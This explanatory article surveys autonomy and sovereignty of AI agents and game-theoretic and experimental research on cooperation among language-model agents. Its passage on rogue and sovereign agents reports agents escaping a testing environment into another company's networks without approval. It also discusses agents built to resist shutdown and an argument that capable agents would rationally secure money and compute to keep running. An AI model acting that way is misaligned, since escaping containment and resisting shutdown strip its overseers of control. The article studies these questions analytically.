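# Sovereignty and autonomy of AI agents: can many free agents coexist without central control?

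## What is a society of free AI agents?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking its own actions. Most agents act for a principal, a person or organisation such as a shopper or a hospital. A society of free AI agents would be a large population of these systems on networks where no single authority can give orders to all of them. The agents would have many different principals, or perhaps one day none. Philosophers have asked since at least the seventeenth century whether people could live together without such an authority, and computer scientists have asked a similar question about programs since the 1980s.

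A society of free AI agents has no central control, meaning that no single authority can command every agent and enforce its commands. An agent whose owner can switch it off at any moment still counts as free, provided that no one party can switch off every agent. Freedom in this sense is much weaker than sovereignty, which requires that no outside party can override the agent or switch it off, and that the agent controls the resources it runs on.

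Today's agents run on language models, which are neural networks that produce text in reply to text. The software around the model, called the harness, turns it into an agent. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a calendar or a payment account. When the model writes down an action, the harness carries it out, returns the result as new text, and prompts it for the next step. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, list OpenClaw, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots as products of this kind. In their example, a professor's agent that follows new research for him sends a question directly to a student's agent and gets an answer, and the two people only hear about it afterwards.

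### Teams and populations

Those two agents already form a multi-agent system, which *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines as a computer-based system of several interacting intelligent agents. The definition also requires each agent to recognise when it must hand control back to humans, a condition that a free society might not meet. It is otherwise broad enough to cover both a team with one job and a crowd of strangers.

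Early research on distributed AI, the study of problems that several machines solve together, focused on teams. The field's first workshop brought together 22 people in June 1980. *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI* (Davis, 1980) described the aim as cooperation "between willing entities" and set aside the problem of enforcing compromise between incompatible ones. In the contract net, one of the projects at the workshop, a processor with too large a problem splits it and broadcasts the pieces. Idle processors bid for the pieces they are suited to, and the first processor awards each piece to the bidder it prefers. The processors don't pay each other and have no reason to misreport what they can do.

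Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, named this the "benevolent agent assumption" and dropped it. In one of their examples, an automated secretary must agree on a schedule with another secretary while representing its own owner's wishes. Such agents have some interests in common and others in conflict. Dropping the assumption changed the research question. Durfee and Rosenschein (1994), in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote that work on teams took for granted that agents would share tasks and tell the truth, whereas work on self-interested agents had to find the conditions under which they would choose to.

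Durfee and Rosenschein also warned that an observer cannot tell a team from a population of rivals by watching it, because well-meaning agents also get in each other's way. The warning applies to most of the recent experiments, where a failure to coordinate among agents with different principals is not by itself evidence that their interests conflict. Chugh and colleagues gave language-model agents a secretary's job, booking meetings between a professor and students, with a separate agent for each person and none acting in bad faith. In one configuration, a professor's agent and a single student's agent exchanged 162 messages on average to arrange one meeting, since they kept acknowledging each other's pleasantries after they had booked it. In another, the professor's agent failed in every run to find a time for a group of three or more teaching assistants, because it held each conversation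 in a separate context and could not combine the replies. When the researchers let it keep all the conversations in one context, its success rate with seven assistants rose from 0% to 90%.

### Four requirements for a society

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a population of agents must have four properties to count as a society, though the list may not be complete.

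The first is individualised objectives. Each agent pursues its own interests, or its user's, independently of any goal of the system as a whole. Agents may have identical objectives, such as traders who all want profit, but each must be able to keep pursuing its own objective when that conflicts with the objectives of other agents or the platform. A coding system with a planner, an executor and a reviewer doesn't qualify, because its agents do different jobs but have no purpose apart from producing the code.

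The second is rules and governance, the shared constraints that determine what agents may do, what information they can see, how to resolve conflicts and what happens after a violation. Lee and colleagues' example of failure is an open network in which agents across the internet each gather information, post and negotiate for their own user, with no common norms or procedure for disputes. These agents may interact constantly, but they don't form a collective.

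The third requirement is autonomy. A user may set the high-level goal, but the agent itself must make most of the decisions. Trading algorithms on a stock exchange are numerous, have rival objectives and operate under strict rules, but they don't meet this requirement because they execute strategies that their firms programmed in advance. Any society on the exchange would therefore consist of the firms.

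The last property, scale and complexity, requires a large population whose members keep interacting over time, producing patterns that nobody could predict from a single member. Two or three agents negotiating a price are too few. Commercial chatbots operate at a large enough scale, with billions of users, but they form no lasting relationships and don't influence one another.

By this standard, no AI society exists yet. Even Moltbook, a social network for agents, clearly meets only the scale criterion, since it is unclear from its public posts how much of the behaviour comes from users' prompting. Lee and colleagues also expect the second and third properties to conflict, because overly strict rules suppress autonomy, while overly weak ones may leave no meaningful interaction to study.

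The second property is a problem for anyone who hopes for order without central control. Lee and colleagues describe the rules as constraints "imposed by the societal system or platform hosting them". If a host has to impose the rules, then free agents on an open network cannot form a society by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. But social contract theory, which Lee and colleagues cite in support, describes shared constraints that the members themselves accept as the terms of living together, so the population exists before the rules do.

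Chugh and colleagues define an agentic society as one whose agents represent independent principals, work on tasks with real consequences, coordinate without humans in the loop, and compete as well as collaborate. Under this definition, which doesn't mention rules, the open network is already a society, though perhaps a bad one. Chugh and colleagues do think it needs rules, and they propose software to support them, from unforgeable identities to institutions that investigate and punish misconduct. They leave the question of who should write those institutions' policies to later work. Their looser definition is the more useful of the two here because it lets us ask, as a question of fact rather than of definition, whether agents that start without a rule-giver can produce rules and then keep them.

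### Designer, commander, enforcer

"Without central control" can mean that nobody designed all the agents, that nobody commands them, or that nobody punishes them. A system can lack one of these kinds of control and still have another. Road traffic, for example, has no central designer, because many companies build the cars and many people learn to drive them. It also has no central commander, because no office tells each driver which road to take. But the police and the courts enforce its rules. Some of those rules would survive without enforcement. Drivers would still keep to the same side of the road as everyone else to avoid head-on collisions, but they would have a reason to break the speed limit, because they would arrive sooner.

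A common designer's influence on AI agents is harder to remove than it looks. Durfee and Rosenschein already doubted that anyone could say how much a common designer must specify before a population becomes a team. For example, it is unclear whether agents form a team if a legislature lays down laws they must all be built to obey, but very different agents come and go with their own plans. The same question arises today because agents with thousands of different principals may run on the same few models. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of 50 GPT agents a choice of roads and a routing tip. When they added a sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road without being told to, leaving the other nearly empty, and average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Agents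 from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not become fixed on one road. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 humans, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the humans 44.

A population of agents can also have a designer but no central controller. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), all the agents run on the same unchanging model and differ only in their prompts. Each has a condition that makes it eligible to act, a policy for acting, a fixed bid and a running balance of wealth. The agents coordinate through economic exchange, with none of them in charge, but they had no say in the rules of that economy, which the designer wrote.

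The opposite of a society of free agents is a single agent that makes every decision. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), several researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In one arrangement, a single agent served everybody. In another, each researcher had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value and the separate agents achieved 30%. This gap mainly shows what is lost when many agents replace one. It doesn't quite measure the value of a central agent that governs others, because the single agent saw every request at once and took every action itself, with no other agents to persuade or punish.

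Under full central control, one party both gives the orders and enforces them. A population of agents without such control can still have enforcers with limited reach, such as a marketplace that can ban a cheating agent from its own site but has no power over other sites.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Enforcement matters most for rules that an agent gains by breaking, such as the speed limit. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model of this situation called the prisoner's dilemma. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are from the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The first number in each cell is agent A's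 payoff and the second is agent B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the top left cell, both agents cooperate and each gets 3. If A alone defects, play moves to the bottom left cell and A gets 5, so A has a reason to switch. B has the same reason. In the top right cell, A cooperates while B defects, and A gets 0 but would get 1 by defecting too. The bottom left cell is the same with the roles reversed. In the remaining cell, the bottom right, both defect and each gets 1. An agent that switches alone from there gets 0, so neither has a reason to switch.

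A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. It is named after the mathematician John Nash. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. If the agents took turns exploiting each other, each would get 5 and 0 in alternate rounds and average 2.5, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

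The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The name comes from a later story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to testify against each other. Two points in the entry matter for AI agents. First, a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better for it whatever the other does. The bad result therefore doesn't depend on stupidity or suspicion, and greater intelligence alone would not let agents escape it. Second, ordinary trade has the same structure. Suppose two traders each hold a cap worth 1 to its holder and 3 to the other trader, and each must decide whether to hand it over without seeing the other's choice. If they exchange caps, each gets 3, and if both keep their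 caps, each has 1. If only one hands over its cap, that trader has nothing and the other has 4.

Some bad outcomes are not equilibria. In Ezaki and colleagues' traffic jam, any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching roads on its own. Agents that reasoned better about one another could therefore have left the jam without help. In mutual defection, by contrast, no agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

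In 1985, Rosenschein and Genesereth proposed a way for agents to resolve conflicts such as the prisoner's dilemma by making deals. Each agent names the set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, an outcome in the overlap becomes the deal, and the agents must carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent would accept either mutual cooperation or the outcome in which it alone defects. The two sets overlap only at mutual cooperation, so the agents settle there. The proof assumes that each agent takes the other to be rational, which may be reasonable. It also assumes that agents who have made a deal "are all compelled" to perform it, but the model does not include anyone to enforce the deal.

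The philosopher Thomas Hobbes identified that gap in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that without a common power they all fear, people live in a war of everyone against everyone, and their agreements cannot end it, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He proposed a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who breaks an agreement.

In *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1981) asked under what conditions self-interested individuals would cooperate "without central authority". He modelled them as pairs who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Repetition lets each player respond to a defection in a later round, which is impossible in a single game.

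## What would make an AI agent independent?

The players in Axelrod's model are free to decide whether to cooperate, but they did not choose the payoffs they pursue, and the model includes no one who could remove them from the game. A real AI agent has a principal who gave it a task, a developer who trained its model and usually a company whose computers it runs on, each with some power over it. Its independence therefore has several parts, which can be roughly ordered.

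| | What the agent decides | Who can still overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of means** | How to carry out a task | Its principal, its developer and its host |
| **Choice of goals** | What to pursue, and whose requests to take on | Anyone who can retrain it, edit it or stop it |
| **Control of resources** | How to earn and spend what it needs to keep running | Its host, and any supplier it cannot replace |
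| **Freedom from override** | Whether to comply when someone tells it to stop | No single party, though many acting together might |

The ladder needs a column for who can overrule the agent because an agent is autonomous in relation to someone and in some respect, as the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995). In a later commentary for *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin, he added that an agent may be autonomous in its planning but not in its permission to act, or autonomous for one resource but not another. For example, a shopping agent may be able to pick the shop without its owner's approval but not set the budget.

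### Choosing the means

Castelfranchi calls freedom over means alone "executive autonomy". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades this kind of freedom by the user's role. Its running example is an agent that helps produce a report on generative AI use in the United States. At level 1 the user is the operator, who plans the work and does the searching while the agent suggests search terms and writes summaries on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work, though the user can take over any of it at any time. At level 3 the agent does the work itself and consults the user about preferences, such as which literature to explore further. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent asks only when it is stuck, for instance at a login page,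 or before it takes a step with serious consequences. At level 5 the user can only watch or press an emergency off-switch.

The essay treats an agent's level of autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from the agent's ability. A very capable agent stays at a low level if it must ask before every action, while one that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised. To measure the level, the essay proposes that an agent first try a set of tasks alone, and that the user then step in a little more each round until the agent reaches a target score. But the test doesn't cleanly separate agents that fail alone because their developers made them wait for approval from those that fail because they aren't good enough.

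All five levels concern means. Even at level 5, the user made the request and holds the off-switch.

### Choosing the goals

An agent has goal autonomy, also called motivational autonomy, if it acts on its own motives and does not simply execute someone's orders. Such an agent can still work for others. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) defined goal adoption as taking on a goal because one believes another agent has it, and keeping it only as long as one believes so. An agent may do this in exchange for something, as Adam Smith's butcher supplies dinner for payment, because both agents want the same result, or occasionally out of altruism. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) summarises the principle more strictly, saying that an agent adopts a goal only if it believes that doing so will serve a goal it already has. Under this principle,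 a principal who gives the agent an order must also give it a reason to obey, such as payment.

Castelfranchi's 1995 design also protects an agent's beliefs. Promises and threats can change what the agent wants to do, but not what it believes. For example, a builder could pay an inspection agent to report that a bridge is safe, but the payment wouldn't convince the agent that it is, because payment isn't evidence of safety.

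In *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, the computer scientists Luck and d'Inverno defined autonomy entirely in terms of goals. On what they call the strong view, an autonomous agent generates its own goals, and an agent either does this or doesn't. The weak view, common in practical work, equates autonomy with independence from others, which comes in degrees. They preferred the strong view as theory, since an agent can depend on others for help and still be autonomous. An autonomous agent's goals come from motivations, which are standing desires or preferences. Greed, for example, may produce the goal of robbing a bank. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe added in *Autonomy: Variable and Generative* that motivations can vary in strength. Hunger grows while an agent goes without food and falls when it eats, so the same surroundings can lead to different goals at different times.

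The strong view also avoids an infinite regress. If an agent got its goal from another agent, which got it from a third, the chain must end at someone who came up with the goal. For the scheduling agents in Chugh and colleagues' experiment, that is the professor or the student. On this view, the agents are not autonomous, however little supervision they get.

When a task is broad, means and goals become hard to tell apart. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that a user can now give an agent an instruction as general as "make money". The agent then has to decide what to sell, to whom and at what price, and each decision gives it a smaller goal that nobody assigned.

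### Are trained goals an agent's own?

Developers train a model's dispositions into it, but a test of autonomy based on the origin of goals would also disqualify people, who don't choose to feel hunger or fear. This is a problem for the argument by Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, that current AI systems lack genuine autonomy because they operate within the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. Castelfranchi groups the motives that evolution gave an organism with those that an engineer designed, calling both inborn or given goals. The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, quoted in Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, dismissed the idea of a person free of every external influence as "a philosophical fantasy".

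A more useful question is who can change an agent's goals now. Evolution can't revise the drives of a living person, but a developer can retrain a model, and the new version may then replace the old one in every agent that uses it. An agent with trained goals may therefore be autonomous from its user, whose requests it can refuse, without being autonomous from its developer. Luck and d'Inverno pointed out that, by definition, nobody can control a strongly autonomous agent from outside, but that designers can still guide it through the motivations they build in. A single developer could shape the goals of many free agents this way without giving them orders.

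### Paying its own way

An agent that chooses its own goals still needs a computer to pursue them. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) described an agent as autonomous or dependent with respect to a particular resource it needs for a particular goal. They noted that joining an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but may also give the agent powers that increase its autonomy. Today's agents are typically what *Self-Sovereign Agent* calls resource-dependent, because a human operator provides their computing and tools.

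Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and plans, decides and acts without needing continued human participation. Such an agent works without real-time oversight, covers its own costs, is hard for any single party to shut down, and adapts when its environment changes. The path to self-sovereignty has four levels.

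At level 1, a human sponsor pays for everything and can stop the agent by withdrawing its accounts. A level 2 agent holds its own money and covers its own costs, a condition that the paper writes as

E[R] ≥ C

where E[R] is the revenue that the agent expects over some period and C is what it spends in that period on running its model, on tools, on storage, on transaction fees and on failed attempts. An agent that expects to earn $50 a week and costs $40 a week to run meets the condition. The company that hosts it can still switch it off, whatever its balance. Level 3 adds persistence, so that the end of one running copy is no longer the end of the agent. At level 4 the agent can also revise its own strategies and code.

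None of these levels requires the agent to choose its goals. Qu and colleagues analyze only agents whose developer sets a fixed top-level objective. Such an agent could outlast its developer and still pursue the developer's objective. It would be self-sovereign in their sense but not autonomous on Luck and d'Inverno's strong view.

Whether agents can support themselves for long is also uncertain. Qu and colleagues cite benchmarks on which agents earn enough to cover their costs on a range of tasks, but most of these benchmarks test isolated tasks, which is very different from running a business for months.

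Even an agent that supports itself depends on whoever sells it computing. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, regards the cost of running a large model as the only intrinsic limit on how far such agents could multiply. Paying for computing does not by itself put an agent under the seller's control. People buy food and countries import fuel without losing their independence, provided they can change supplier. Burgess (2026) likewise holds, in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, that an agent with no alternative to one supplier has in effect promised away its independence. Sovereignty in the strict sense requires more than a choice of suppliers, because an agent that rents every machine controls its budget but not the resources it runs on, and the sellers could end it if they all refused to serve it.

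Poverty could limit an agent as much as refusal. Ball expects competition among agents to push the price of online piecework down to subsistence. An agent that must accept any job to pay for its next hour of computing could make little use of its freedom to choose its own goals.

### Freedom from being overridden

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, use "sovereignty" narrowly, to mean that no single party can in practice end a system's operation. An agent can be sovereign in this sense without having authority over anyone or a right to exist. Its sovereignty is infrastructural, inherited from the technical properties of the systems it runs on, whereas a state's is institutional and rests on law and recognition by other states.

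A blockchain is one such system. It is a shared record that many independent computers maintain. A program stored on it runs by their common rules, so no single operator can halt or alter it unless its author allowed for that. Hu and Rong use "hardness" to mean how strongly infrastructure resists one-sided intervention or collapse. An agent on a single company's cloud has low hardness, however sophisticated it is, but it could gain hardness by moving to other infrastructure, without any change to its program.

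An agent can therefore have either autonomy or sovereignty without the other. A cloud agent may make every decision itself even though its operator can shut it down with one command. A blockchain program that follows a few rigid rules decides almost nothing, yet no single party can stop it. An agent doesn't have to gain each level of independence in order, since it could be free from override without choosing its goals or even its means.

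Sovereignty can also be partial. Hu and Rong discuss Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the researcher Andy Ayrey. It obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, but the social network where it posted could have suspended its account at any time. Another agent, Freysa, guarded a prize fund that people could win only by persuading it to pay out, so it was sovereign over that one decision. On the platform Spore.fun, agents issue their own tokens and can create further agents. Hu and Rong rate these agents as nearly maximally sovereign because not even the developers can terminate them.

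That rating looks generous. Hu and Rong themselves say an agent depends on layers of infrastructure, from undersea cables up to hardware that seals its program off from the machine's owner, and is vulnerable to a failure at any of them. The sealed hardware, for instance, stops the owner from reading or changing the program, but the owner can still unplug the machine. Even if no single party can stop an agent, several together may be able to, although a court that ordered it stopped might find nobody who could carry out the order alone.

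### Rogue agents and sovereign agents

An agent that has escaped its instructions may still be easy to stop. Ball gives the example of OpenAI agents that exploited weaknesses in the company's internal testing environment, reached the open internet and got into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents were rogue, because no human knew of this or approved it. But they were not sovereign, because their weights, the numbers that make up the model, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, and someone could have cut the power as a last resort. The agents also did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on. Conversely, a self-sovereign agent, which nobody can stop, might support itself lawfully and never go rogue.

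Ball thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable. One of his reasons is that any sufficiently capable agent with a long-term objective may find it rational to preserve its access to money and computing, because it would fail without them. This explains why an agent might seek independence but not how it would achieve it, and the agents in the incident did not act on any such motive. His other reason is harder to dismiss. Some people, a few with considerable resources, have told him they intend to release such agents.

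### What counts as one agent?

These definitions all refer to "the agent", but it can be hard to say what counts as one agent. A program can run as a thousand copies, which start out identical and then receive different messages and store different memories. Qu and colleagues describe the copies of a level 3 agent as a lineage, and attribute persistence to the lineage as a whole. To hold agents responsible, Ball considers telling them apart either by model family, so that all agents on the same model share one reputation, or by each running instance.

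The right unit for counting agents depends on the purpose. For switching an agent off, the unit is the lineage, because ending one copy leaves the others running. For understanding who decides what, it is the running instance with its own goal and memory. Two copies working for rival buyers will bid against each other even though they have the same weights, and counting by model would miss that competition. But counting by instance can overstate the number of independent judgments, because copies of one model may all make the same choice, as Ezaki and colleagues' GPT agents did when they crowded onto one road.

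Copying also makes it unclear who owes what. If an agent agrees to deliver a report and its owner then copies the agent, the copy may or may not owe the report too.

### Cooperation from promises

Promise theory implies that the copy owes nothing unless it makes the promise itself. Mark Burgess proposed the theory in 2004 to describe CFEngine, software that manages data centres through autonomous agents. Its basic rule is "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." According to *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026), an agent either decides for itself or can veto what others suggest, and a promise is only a declaration of intent. It guarantees nothing and creates no obligation. Autonomous agents can therefore cooperate only through promises that each makes voluntarily.

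Suppose a ferry company's agent needs weather forecasts. Its ferries sail only in the south, and it would also like tide tables. A weather agent promises forecasts for the north and south coasts. This promise alone has no effect on the ferry agent, which could delete every forecast unread. The ferry agent must separately promise to use what the weather agent sends. The theory marks an offer with a plus sign and an acceptance with a minus sign.

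| Promise | Content |
|---|---|
| Weather agent to ferry agent (+) | Forecasts for the north coast and the south coast |
| Ferry agent to weather agent (−) | To use forecasts for the south coast, and tide tables |
| Overlap, if both keep their promises | Forecasts for the south coast |

Only the overlap passes from one agent to the other. The ferry agent ignores the northern forecasts, and it gets no tide tables because nobody offered them. If the weather agent sent its forecasts without any arrangement and tried to make the ferry agent use them, Burgess would call this an imposition, which he compares to throwing a ball to someone who isn't expecting it.

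Burgess concludes that the receiver always ultimately determines the outcome, which he calls the Downstream Principle. Responsibility also moves to the receiver, so if the forecasts stop and a ferry sails into a storm, the ferry agent should have arranged a second source. That is sensible advice for the ferry agent's designer, but using it to assign blame would let the weather agent harm its customers by breaking its promises. Burgess leaves blame in that sense to norms and the law.

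The ferry agent can also check the forecasts against the actual weather, and how often it does so depends on trust. In Burgess's model, the rate of checking rises with the square root of the shortfall in trustworthiness, so a ferry agent that accepts no risk checks twice as often when the shortfall is four times as large. The formula comes from an analogy with energy in physics, not from measurements of agents. Even without the analogy, an agent that can trust its supplier saves the work of checking.

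*A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) points out that soldiers can refuse to follow orders, and treats even subordination as keeping a voluntary promise to obey. The theory therefore suits a population that nobody commands. It can be this general because it requires very little of an agent, not even goals of its own. For example, an electronic resistor can promise a resistance of 500 ohms, to within 5%.

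AI agents only partly fit the theory's assumption of autonomy. If a company can switch off the weather agent, the agent's promise of forecasts is worth little unless the company also promises to keep it running. The more parties can override an agent, the more promises its partners need before they can rely on it.

If the weather agent wants payment, the ferry agent must promise to pay and the weather agent must promise to accept the money, so a simple sale takes four promises. The weather agent may promise to send forecasts only once it has been paid, while the ferry agent promises to pay only once the forecasts arrive. Then neither will begin, even if both are sincere. If one does go first, the other can keep what it received and give nothing in return.

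## Why do free agents fail to cooperate when all would gain?

In the stalled sale, the weather agent and the ferry agent both want to trade, but each waits for the other to go first. A failure like this can have three causes: the agents' incentives may conflict, they may have no way to choose among several equilibria, or they may not know what the others will do.

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off if none cooperates. The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player example, and the public goods game is the standard example for larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on the public goods game and two others. In the public goods game, each player has one unit, which it can keep or put into a common pot. The pot doubles and is shared equally among all the players, including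 those that kept their unit. In a group of four, a contributor gets back only half of its own unit, so it does better by keeping the unit whatever the others do. But each player ends up with 2 units if everyone contributes and only 1 if nobody does. The incentive to keep the unit grows with the size of the group, because a contributor gets back less of it, only about 0.03 among 64 players.

In another of their games, each player has one unit, and a disaster strikes unless at least half the players contribute theirs. Each player gets 2 if the group averts the disaster, plus 1 if it kept its unit. With four players, it is an equilibrium for exactly two to contribute. If either contributor withdrew, the disaster would strike and that player would have 1 instead of 2. A third contributor would give up its unit for nothing. There are six ways to choose the two contributors, so there are six such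 equilibria, and each player prefers the three in which it keeps its unit. In a seventh equilibrium, nobody contributes, because a lone contributor would lose its unit and the disaster would still strike.

Even agents that want the same outcome can fail to cooperate because they lack information. A player in the disaster game might be willing to contribute if one other player did, but if it can't see what the others are doing, it risks wasting its contribution. Talking can solve this problem and also help agents settle on one equilibrium. Talking helps less in a social dilemma, where an agent can announce that it will contribute and then keep its unit.

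### A fishery worked by hand

All three causes can ruin a commons, which is a shared, renewable resource that collapses if its users together take too much. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents catch as much as they choose, and then the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If five agents take 10 tons each, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, so the agents can repeat this forever. If one agent takes 20 tons every month while the others still take 10, the lake is empty in the third month.

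| Month | Stock at the start | Total catch | Left in the lake | Stock after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

In the third month the agents want 60 tons, but only 40 are left.

The greedy agent has also hurt itself, since it ends up with at most 60 tons instead of the 120 that restraint would have brought it over a year. Greed benefits an agent only if the others catch less to make up for it. Suppose the agent takes 20 tons once, so that the next month starts with 80. The five agents can then restore the stock to 100 by catching only 30 tons between them, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 26 tons instead of 20, and each of the others gets 16. The group loses 10 tons, but the greedy agent comes out ahead because the others make most of the cuts needed for the stock to recover. If all five reason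 this way and take 20 tons in the same month, they empty the lake.

The agents also need to know what the others have taken. The sustainable catch is half the current stock, so after one month of overfishing, it is no longer safe for everyone to go back to 10 tons. If the stock is down to 80 tons, taking 50 leaves 30, which doubles to 60. Taking 50 again leaves 10, which doubles to only 20. To prevent this, the agents have to notice the change and agree on new shares.

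### Language-model agents in a commons

Piatti and colleagues tested language-model agents on this lake problem in a simulation called GovSim, which also included a pasture and a river with the same mathematics. Each month, five copies of one model privately chose how much to take, saw what each had taken, and could then talk. The researchers tested fifteen models, all now long out of date. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for twelve months in 53% of runs, while most models never did. When the researchers stopped the four most successful models from talking, overuse rose by 22%.

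Many of these agents seem to have failed because they didn't work out the consequences of their catches. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The resource then lasted four months longer on average, although the agents stood to gain just as much from overfishing as before. The sentence may also have helped by giving all five agents the same number to aim at.

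Newer models can still fail to cooperate when they cannot talk. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim without communication, using Qwen3.5, a 2026 model. On average, the resource lasted for 27% of the twelve rounds. Asking each agent to predict how much the others would harvest and choose its best response raised this only to 32%, because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. The agents did much better when the researchers told them to work out whether they were competing for the same resource and to divide it using their labels, A0 to A4. The resource then lasted for 85% of the rounds, even though nothing stopped an agent from taking more than its share.

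Apparent greed over a shared resource may also be impatience. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four copies of a model played households that produce electricity by day and need it at night. Each household was 2.75 kilowatt-hours short every night, or 11 in total, and could draw on a shared reserve that replenished itself. The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity running, warned it that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, and gave the agents no way to communicate. The agents preserved the reserve when it could replace 11 kilowatt-hours or more per round, but when it could replace at most 9.17, they nearly emptied it within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. To prevent this, each household needed to give up only about half a kilowatt-hour of the 10 it used each night.

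The researchers also calculated what purely self-interested households would do, depending on how much they valued the future. Households that valued electricity in the next round at 95% of electricity now preserved the reserve. At 90% they drained it, much as the real agents did. Electricity twelve rounds ahead keeps 54% of its value at the first rate and 28% at the second. Sufficiently patient selfish agents would therefore have saved the reserve. The real agents weren't necessarily impatient, since poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve replenishes could have produced the same decline. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini agents but not for GPT or Grok agents.

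### Hundreds of agents

These experiments used groups of four or five. To study larger groups, Willis and colleagues asked three models to write their strategies as computer programs, so that hundreds of agents could play without calling the model for every move. Half the prompts asked for strategies that served the group, and half for selfish ones. The researchers then simulated 512 users who played in groups and tended to copy the choices of users who had earned more. The table shows the welfare each population eventually reached, from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

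| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Commons | 91% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish strategies. Chance explains part of the difference from the smaller groups. If half of all users are cooperative, about one in sixteen groups of four consists entirely of cooperators, who earn a lot and attract imitators. This almost never happens in groups of 64, so nearly every cooperator plays alongside selfish agents that earn more.

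The researchers supplied the selfish strategies, so the results show what imitation favours once such strategies exist, not how selfish agents would be if left alone. The players were also anonymous, could not talk, and saw only how many had cooperated in the previous round. Even when every agent used one of Gemini's group-minded strategies, groups of 64 in the commons game reached only about 50%.

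### Failure without greed

Agents can also fail where intelligent selfishness would have led them to a good result. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and one last chance to send it to one of two servers. The larger server could process six jobs and the smaller one two. The larger one had just recovered from a failure, and the researchers showed all the agents a record of a job it had completed. With four of the five models, nearly every agent then chose the larger server, which processed six jobs while the smaller one stood idle.

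Each agent on the crowded server had a six-in-nine chance of success, and any one of them could have guaranteed success by switching to the smaller server. The group completes the most jobs, eight, when seven agents choose the larger server and two choose the smaller. There are 36 ways to choose those two agents, and all of them are equilibria, but an agent can't tell from the record whether it should be one of the two.

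Since the agents had the same information and chose at the same moment, they had no basis for choosing differently. The best such agents can do is choose at random. If each picks the larger server with a probability of 0.74, they complete 7.4 jobs on average. Telling the agents how many rivals they had did not reduce crowding overall in the two models given this information. Giving each agent a different random number, without explaining what it was for, helped in two other models. Completed jobs rose from 6 to 7.25 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from about 5 to 7.25 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When all nine GPT agents received the same number, they completed fewer jobs than with no number. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents crowded onto the larger server in every case.

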